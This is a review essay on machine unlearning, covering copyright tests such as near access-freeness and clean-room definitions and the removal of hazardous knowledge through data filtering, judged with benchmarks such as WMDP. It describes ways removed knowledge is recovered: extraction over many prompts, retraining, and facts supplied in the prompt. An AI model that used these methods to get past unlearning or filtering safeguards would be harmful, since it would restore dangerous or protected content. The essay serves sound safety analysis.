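Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, object to using differential privacy and near access-freeness for copyright. Both treat a model as safe if it behaves much as it would have without a given work. That suits privacy, where the ideal is that a person's record leaves no trace. But copyright exists to encourage new work, partly by letting later authors learn from earlier ones. A model that had taken nothing from a book would not have learned its facts, ideas or method, all of which the law leaves free to use. It would also be unable to parody the book, which the law often permits.

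In their terms, privacy protects content and copyright protects expression, so a test borrowed from privacy is too broad for copyright. It is also too narrow, because a model that never had access to a work can pass the test even if it copied the same expression from another work. CommonCanvas is an example.

The charge of breadth is correct in principle, but how much it matters depends on k. Suppose a biography is the only source for the fact that a certain general had a wooden leg. Asked about his injuries, a model that wasn't trained on the book answers "a wooden leg" once in a thousand attempts. Without a limit, a model trained on the book would give that answer nine times out of ten, which is 900 times as often. With k at 5, the limit is 32 times the untrained model's rate, so the trained model could hardly ever state a fact that copyright doesn't protect. With k at 10, the limit is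 1,024 times, which leaves the model free to state the fact but still prevents it from reciting a page of the biography. Facts are usually much shorter than protected passages, so a well-chosen k can separate them fairly well.

It separates them badly in fiction, where invented details are as short as true ones. Kramer's candy would pass the test as easily as the general's leg. So would each of the other 642 answers, because the definition applies to one prompt at a time, whereas the court considered all the answers together.

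Elkin-Koren and colleagues prove that a developer can't solve the problem by letting only the biography's safe model learn from the book's unprotected ideas, because a work that influences its own safe model must also influence the safe models for all the others. Building such a model would also require a way to separate ideas from expression, and a developer who had one could apply it to the outputs directly.

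### The clean room

Cohen agrees that near access-freeness falls short, but thinks a better definition is possible. He proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user copy training data word for word. With a limit of k bits per prompt, a user can extract a passage k bits at a time without knowing anything about it beforehand. If k is 10 and the passage takes 5,000 bits to encode, 500 prompts may be enough.

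A single prompt can defeat the method of combining two half-models. Suppose a user describes a novel's unprotected ideas precisely enough to identify it. The half-model trained on the novel outputs only its text, while the other spreads its probability evenly over every possible text. Only the novel has any probability under both, so after scaling, the combined model outputs it with certainty. This doesn't violate the definition, because k is enormous for that prompt, but the novel is still copied. Real models don't behave so neatly, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in practice.

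His alternative borrows from clean-room design, in which engineers reproduce what a product does without ever seeing how the original was made. He imagines training a second model after removing a work and everything that stems from it, such as adaptations, and letting the same user work with that model instead. The user may know the work's ideas. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if

- any user whose chance of copying in this clean room is at most β
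- has a chance of copying in the real world of at most κ.

For example, suppose β is one in a million and κ is one in a thousand. A user who asks for a story about a school for wizards, and who would almost never have copied Rowling in the clean room, has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of copying her by accident. Cohen calls this user blameless. The guarantee doesn't cover a user who pastes in a chapter and asks for it back, because he would have copied it in the clean room too. The definition covers everything a user does with the model, so splitting an attack over 500 prompts doesn't evade it.

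The clean room also deals with a legal objection. Cohen reports that Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann consider near access-freeness wrong on the law, because it is no defence to say that you would have copied the work from somewhere else. The same criticism applies to a model retrained without a publisher's file if the data still contain long quotations from the novel. Removing everything that stems from the work prevents the model from copying it from another source, while leaving facts and general ideas available. For copyright, a model trained this way is a more suitable comparison than the retraining standard's model, which excludes only a single file.

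It is also much harder to construct, and Cohen acknowledges that a developer would need an actual record of which works in the training data stem from which others. He proves that differential privacy makes a training method clean, but only if the data are "golden", meaning roughly that no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. Differential privacy limits the effect of any single item, so removing the only item that stems from a novel can't change the chance of copying very much. With ε at 3, for instance, including that item could raise a chance of one in a million to about 20 in a million, plus the small allowance δ. But any work popular enough to worry about has given rise to reviews, fan fiction, memes and Halloween costumes. Cohen thinks it unrealistic to gather enough golden data to train a large general-purpose model, though smaller collections might qualify.

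Training with differential privacy, the method Cohen uses to satisfy the clean-room definition, would also bring back part of Elkin-Koren and colleagues' objection. The definition allows a model to repeat a fact that appears in only one biography, but differential privacy makes such a fact hard to learn.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as an idea. Cohen deliberately leaves that and substantial similarity to the law, so the mathematics holds however judges decide. If a detailed plot is expression, as Stein's ruling suggests, then a user who types one in and asks for the novel has brought protected material into the clean room, but if it is an idea, the user is entitled to bring it. A developer therefore can't use the guarantee to decide whether to let a model retell the story of *A Game of Thrones*.

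Protecting blameless users may matter more to users than to publishers. US copyright law generally holds people liable for infringement even if they didn't mean to copy, and a user usually can't check whether a paragraph from a chatbot resembles some book. Cohen wants developers to cover the costs of users who copy through no fault of their own. The Munich court reached a comparable result through different reasoning when it held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics, rather than the users who typed the simple prompts.

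### What copyright benchmarks reward

Tests of unlearning often use copyrighted books and news articles, but they differ on whether a model should retain the facts in them. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark, measures how well models forget a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. One of its tests gives a model the beginning of a passage and compares its continuation with the original. Another asks questions about the content. Yoon and colleagues explain that both tests treat less overlap with the original text or the correct answer as better forgetting, without a detailed comparison with a retrained model.

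The first test fits a copyright request well, but the second is wrong for news, at least when the request is based on copyright, because it penalises a model for correctly stating an earthquake's magnitude. A developer who optimised for this score would remove information that no publisher owns. MUSE was meant to reflect what people who ask for deletion might want in general, and someone with a privacy complaint may well want the facts removed. But a score that combines the two kinds of request can't show whether a method has satisfied either.

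The same test is easier to defend for Harry Potter, because the courts have treated Rowling's invented facts as expression. But MUSE's retained data for the novels come from a fan-written encyclopedia about them. A model retrained without the novels can learn from the encyclopedia who Harry's friends are and how the story ends, as readers could from the Lexicon. So the benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten story facts that are also in the data it is meant to keep. Whether the encyclopedia is lawful depends on how closely it follows Rowling's wording and how much of the story it retells, which the score doesn't measure.

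CoTaEval, also from 2024, was designed for copyright. It measures how closely a model's output resembles protected text and, separately, whether the model can still use the unprotected information in that text. A method that stops a model from reciting a news article but lets it answer questions about the events does well on both. CoTaEval also covers systems that look up a document and put it in the prompt, where removing the document from the training data would achieve nothing. It compared instructions to the model, filters applied while the model writes, and several unlearning methods, and none did well on every measure. The models it tested are now old, but separating wording from facts is still the right approach for non-fiction.

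CoTaEval has the opposite fault to MUSE's when applied to novels. Its test on books rewards a model for summarising them well, but a better and fuller summary comes closer to the one that Stein thought a jury could find infringing. A test suited to fiction would have to prompt the model for the same story at several levels of detail, such as the answer to a single question, a one-paragraph synopsis, a chapter-by-chapter retelling and an outline for a sequel. A developer could reasonably expect a model to give the first two and be more careful with the others, but can't set the exact limit from the novel alone, because a parody or a critical essay may lawfully use more of the plot than a summary that readers would buy instead of the book.

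## Whether removing dangerous knowledge fails if it can be worked out again

A publisher cares about a particular arrangement of words, and Maria cares about her own records and illness. A government that asks a developer to remove H cares about what people could do with H. Someone who works out H from textbooks with a model's help is as dangerous as someone who reads it in a leaked document. According to the open-route argument, deleting every document that describes H fails if a user can still work out H from A, B and C.

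Copyright and privacy both allow some inferences, but no similar principle protects an inference that helps someone cause mass harm. However, the facts needed to make such an inference are in ordinary textbooks. A developer who agrees that a model should be unable to make it must therefore either remove useful science from the model or accept that removal alone is not enough.

### Harmless facts that add up

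Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish knowledge from capability in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. A piece of knowledge, such as a single fact, is fairly contained, and an engineer can look for the documents that state it. A capability combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields, so there may be no set of documents to delete. A model that has lost its examples of software attacks might rebuild them from basic programming concepts. They also warn that a model that has forgotten one way to make a dangerous substance might suggest another that is harder to detect. This is a position paper without experiments, so it gives reasons to test for the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs.

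Bogen and colleagues' example of a school chemistry course shows why deleting the parts is so unattractive. They accept that some data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, are harmful enough in themselves to remove, but most of what goes into a dangerous item is not that harmful on its own. They also point out that knowing a molecule's formula isn't enough to make it. One user may have a complete recipe from elsewhere and need only an explanation of the part he doesn't understand. Another may lack a single piece, such as the details of one reaction, which would look harmless to anyone else.

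Nobody could tell from inspecting the model that the last answer is dangerous, because the danger comes from what the user will add to it. Removing the whole concept of H, as Triantafillou and colleagues recommend for dangerous behaviour, wouldn't help either, because the missing piece is not an example of H.

Users can also supply the forgotten knowledge in a prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes et al., 2024) illustrates this with a model that has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly but leaves "big" and "striped", because the definition of a zebra uses them. If a user then explains what a tiger is, the model can reason about tigers again.

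The researchers conclude that a developer also needs to filter prompts and answers, though they don't expect filters to be perfect. Whether a question is dangerous often depends on context, and when a model refuses to discuss a recipe, a malicious user can infer that the recipe is worth pursuing.

A weakness of the tiger example is that a user who can define a tiger already knows what one is. If only people who already know H can get it out of a model, then removal has worked. The example is worrying only if users can get much more out of the model than they put in. A user might know what H achieves but not how to do it, or have the instructions but lack the skill to follow them.

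### Making H slower and more expensive to reach

On the open-route argument, removal either succeeds completely or fails. The rival view is that removal succeeds to the degree that it increases the time, skill or money someone needs to reach H. Of a thousand people who would misuse a model that recited H on request, perhaps only a handful have the training and patience to assemble H from textbooks. Stopping most of the others would be a large benefit, even though H could still be worked out.

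Policymakers have often defined the danger in these terms. A US executive order on AI, since rescinded, addressed models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire weapons of mass destruction. A model could therefore become safer under that definition even if H could still be derived.

How much protection removal gives depends on the model as well as the data. Suppose that getting from A, B and C to H takes ten steps and that the user can't recognise a mistake. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will get all ten right about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). A newer model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will get all ten right about 82 percent of the time, so most of the protection is gone even though the training data hasn't changed. If the user can check each step and ask again when one is wrong, even the older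 model may reach H.

This is also why the rival view does little for Maria. If the pharmacy letter stays in the data, anyone who wants to know her diagnosis can infer it in one easy step. But if H takes many steps to work out, that may be a real obstacle, at least for a while.

The obstacle's value also depends on what people can do without the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the data they used to train models. They thought that giving such a model a search tool would add little danger, because anyone who did so could search the web directly. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, written in autumn 2026, the lead author calls this argument a case of poor foresight, based too much on the chatbots of 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). O'Brien can write code unaided but still gets enormous help from a group of AI agents that run experiments around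 the clock.

The change of mind is well founded. Early chatbots mostly helped people find documents rather than use them. A model that can plan and carry out much of the work may help a person a great deal, even when every document involved can be found with a web search. Removing documents from the training data does nothing to prevent that kind of help.

### Secrets that people can work out

Governments have long had to protect secrets that outsiders could assemble from public facts. Under US Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items, while leaving the items themselves unclassified, if the compilation reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not. That association or relationship must itself meet the standard for classification.

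Deleting documents that assemble H while keeping the textbooks is similar to classifying a combination of public facts, because both restrict the combination but not the facts themselves. But classification chiefly controls people who handle government information, and it can't stop an outsider from combining the same facts. A language model trained on the textbooks is in the same position as that outsider, but it can repeat the work for anyone who asks.

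US law is stricter about nuclear weapons. The government has read the Atomic Energy Act as covering information about their design from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), it relied on the Act to stop a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop the weapon faster. He issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

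A country that wanted the bomb could have worked out the physics for itself, but Warren thought the time the article would save was a serious enough harm to justify stopping the magazine from publishing it. The injunction lasted about six months. Then a newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher that covered much of the same ground, and the government dropped the case before any higher court had ruled on the merits. The magazine printed the article that November.

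The case supports both sides. Delaying access to a secret that can be worked out can be worthwhile, but the delay ends for everyone once one person publishes the answer. If someone uses a model to work out H and posts it online, the next developer has another document to find and remove.

### What multiple-choice questions could measure

Much of the early evidence on removing hazardous knowledge comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover material that is close to hazardous knowledge but harmless enough to publish. Each has four answers to choose from, so a model that guesses should score 25 percent.

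O'Brien and colleagues found that the biology questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent. For their own tests, they discarded every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options.

A low score was also an unreliable sign of forgetting. Bogen and colleagues cite work in which further training on harmless, unrelated text restored a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards.

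WMDP is least informative about the open-route argument. Its questions are multiple choice, so a user can't supply a missing fact or ask the model to work through a problem. As Bogen and colleagues note, such a test doesn't allow for the open-ended reasoning that matters here. It can show that a model no longer recognises certain facts, but a model that fails every question might still help someone work out the same facts in an hour's discussion.

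### Models that never saw the documents

Because removing knowledge from a finished model is difficult, several groups filtered the training data instead. They trained new models from scratch, so their experiments show what happens when a developer meets the retraining standard perfectly.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. Their filter started with a list of technical terms taken from about 24,000 scientific documents related to the WMDP biology questions. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training data. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier that could approve them. On the questions where each answer was scored separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss of ability outside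 biology.

They deliberately erred towards filtering too much. A word such as "pathogen" appears in many documents that describe nothing dangerous, so the filter will have removed some of the ordinary science from which hazardous knowledge can be worked out, along with the hazardous knowledge itself. The loss of that ordinary science may therefore partly explain the result.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports a smaller effect. The researchers used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained pairs of models with and without that text. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they count only the score above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Scores for general knowledge,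 prose and code didn't fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that know the subject well.

Hazardous text is also hard to define. The researchers added a second check by a much larger model, which had been the best at classifying artificial examples. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers suggest that real documents differed from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too subtle to specify in a prompt.

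Part of the problem is that filtering whole documents is imprecise. A news report about a war may contain two sentences about a disease, and a filter has to keep or discard the whole report. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short quotations in English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens, so that a model would learn from the rest of the report without learning from the two sentences.

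Rathi and Radford lacked the computing power to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained on data filtered token by token predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the matching unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology but not noticeably worse at other subjects.

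The models kept most of their biology knowledge and did not work out medicine from it, which is some evidence against the open-route argument. The evidence isn't strong, because the models were far too small to reason through a long problem. Nobody could derive most of medicine from biology alone anyway, since doctors know which drug works for a disease largely from trials.

### What filtering made harder, and what it left open

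The experiments show that removal works to varying degrees. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to hazardous topics, the models' scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed more than ten times sooner. Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that turns a model's internal representation of a topic into noise. At their largest scale, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after RMU.

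O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone able to retrain a model could probably continue for longer. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material might take much more money and expertise, although nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

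Filtering did not stop models from using material in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, a suppression method that disrupts a model's internal handling of a topic, made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complemented the filter. But none of the defences, alone or together, worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

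Finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than deriving it from general science, and the researchers didn't test whether their models could derive it. A commenter on O'Brien's post about the paper asked whether a model without the explicit knowledge could reconstruct it from first principles. The commenter argued that the only sure way to prevent this was to remove either physics and chemistry or the ability to solve problems, because a model would rebuild the harmful knowledge using the same reasoning that makes it useful. Another commenter found it almost surprising that a model could know chemistry and biology and not infer the harmful knowledge from them.

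The experiments can't settle that objection, because scoring at chance on recall questions shows that a model lacks the facts but hardly anything about what it could work out given time. Current models have difficulty silently combining two remembered facts, but this offers little protection because they can write out their reasoning. Rathi and Radford themselves expect that filtering might at some point stop becoming more effective as models grow. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages a filter missed, or from a handful of examples it finds with a search tool.

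They think filtering would still be useful even then. A model that has to work something out will probably write out a lot of reasoning first, which gives a monitor more to examine than a recited answer would. This argument is a good one when applied to models that run on a developer's own servers, as long as they continue to reason visibly.

Barez and colleagues raise a different worry, that removal could leave blind spots. A model that doesn't understand security flaws may fail to avoid them in its own code, and a model that knows nothing about H may not recognise a question about it. Rathi and Radford tested the second possibility by training models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the harmless ones. Apparently it only had to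 recognise that a subject was unfamiliar. However, the filtered model was worse at telling two areas of medicine apart, so a developer might find it harder to train such a model to answer questions on vaccines but refuse those on dangerous viruses.

### A filter on a leading model

Companies that train the largest models seldom publish experiments like these. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered its open-weights model's training data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. In the same article, Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, complains that such companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

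A more informative case came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and planned to publish its roughly 3 trillion parameters. According to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same announcement, the company removed cybersecurity material from the model's training text and practice exercises but wanted to keep its general programming skill.

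On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. It still did better than the company's previous model, because general progress added more hacking ability than the filter removed. O'Brien calls the results weak and worries that companies are presenting filtering as a robust solution.

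Moonshot's figures don't show why so much of the ability survived. The filter may have missed relevant data. But a model good at writing and correcting code can probably also work out how to attack it, since finding a flaw to fix is much the same task as finding one to exploit. Barez and colleagues had this sort of capability in mind, and it fits the open-route argument better than anything in the experiments on small models, which mostly concerned specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, and they found that it worked less well against general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking seems to fall between the two, because it needs some specialised facts and a lot of ordinary skill.

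### Deleting a result and asking for it back

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes a direct test of whether a model can re-derive knowledge that has been removed. Yang's purpose is to study scientific discovery, not safety. When a model produces a scientific result, it is often hard to tell whether the model discovered the result or remembered it. If the model finds the result again after researchers remove it, memory can't be the explanation.

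The test has three stages:

- Choose a result T and list its "forget-closure". This includes every statement and paraphrase of T, the intermediate results that imply it, and the chains of facts from which someone could reconstruct it.
- Remove the whole closure from the model, and check with indirect questions and further training that it has really gone.
- Give the model only permitted starting points and tools, and ask it to derive T.

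A computer marks the model's answer. If T is a theorem, a proof checker such as Lean has to accept the model's proof. If T is an algorithm, the model's program has to pass hidden tests. Yang suggests starting with a moderately difficult theorem, or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a long text. The paper is a proposal and reports no results.

The definition of the closure needs more work. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so a closure that included every chain leading to T would include the axioms too, leaving the model nothing to start from. Researchers must decide which starting points to allow. The difficulty of the test depends heavily on that decision, because the model may begin one short step from T or have to repeat a century of mathematics. Deep unlearning requires the same choice, but its aim is to make the derivation fail.

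Existing methods also don't reliably remove knowledge, so if the model proves the theorem, a sceptic can say that traces of the old proof survived. Training a new model without the closure would answer that objection but cost much more. If the model fails to prove the theorem, that would show only that this model didn't find a proof under those conditions. A stronger model, or the same one with more time, might succeed.

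With some changes, the proposal could become a useful safety test. Researchers could pick a harmless result that they think is about as far from its textbook ingredients as H is, and train one model with the documents describing it and one without. They could then measure how long people with different levels of training take to reach the result using each model. The difference in time would measure the degree of removal, which WMDP scores can't do. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show how quickly that difference shrinks. Nobody would have to ask a model for anything dangerous, though people could always dispute whether the harmless result was comparable to H.

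### Proofs and experiments

Open problems in mathematics have since provided something close to Yang's test without anyone having to delete anything. No document contains the solution to an open problem, so a model that solves one can't be remembering the answer.

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n* itself. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026. The model used advanced results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed number of only about 10^−38, but still enough to disprove the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

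In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Aaronson's later post *The Mathocalypse*.

These results matter for H because the number theory behind the first one was available to anyone, as A, B and C are, and only the conclusion was missing. If a model can find a conclusion that specialists had missed for eighty years, a developer can't assume that a model can't work out H merely because no training document states it. Scientists could have found many dangerous methods decades ago, and these may well be easier to find than a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

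But mathematics is unusually favourable to this kind of reasoning. A proof contains everything needed to check it, so a model can try an idea, find the mistake and try again without running an experiment. In the ten-step example, the model is like a user who can recognise every error. Laboratory science works differently. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can suggest new drug molecules but can't determine on its own whether they are safe for people, because that takes experiments and trials. Reasoning is similarly limited in showing whether a dangerous process would work. Two plausible accounts may give different values for a quantity that nobody can calculate, so somebody has to measure it.

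Having to run experiments slows people down, but they can still work out H. The retained data may include published measurements, and a user with a laboratory can run tests, report the results to the model and get suggestions for what to try next. He still has to obtain equipment and materials, and he may fail many times or attract attention. The documents that describe H spare him most of this if they record what others measured and which attempts failed.

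That suggests a developer should put measurements and practical details learned by trial and error in the forget set, rather than general principles. A strong model can probably reconstruct a general principle from other parts of science, so deleting it does a lot of damage for little protection. The model is much less able to reconstruct the measurements and practical details. Removing them forces a person to repeat the work, and few users would miss them.

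Some of those few work on vaccines or defences and may need the material that the developer removed. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. In their experiments most of the benefit of filtering came early in training, so they expect that a developer could teach the missing material to a second version without starting again. O'Brien and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for a trusted user. This would work because they found that filtered models can readily use information in the prompt, though attackers can exploit the same ability.

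Neither arrangement would do as much to prevent hacking. Attacks on software, like answers in mathematics, are quick to check. A user can test an attack on his own copy of a program within seconds, so a model trained without the relevant documents can make up for much of what it lacks by trial and error. A developer therefore has to rely more on controlling who uses the model and monitoring what they do with it, and can do neither after publishing the parameters.
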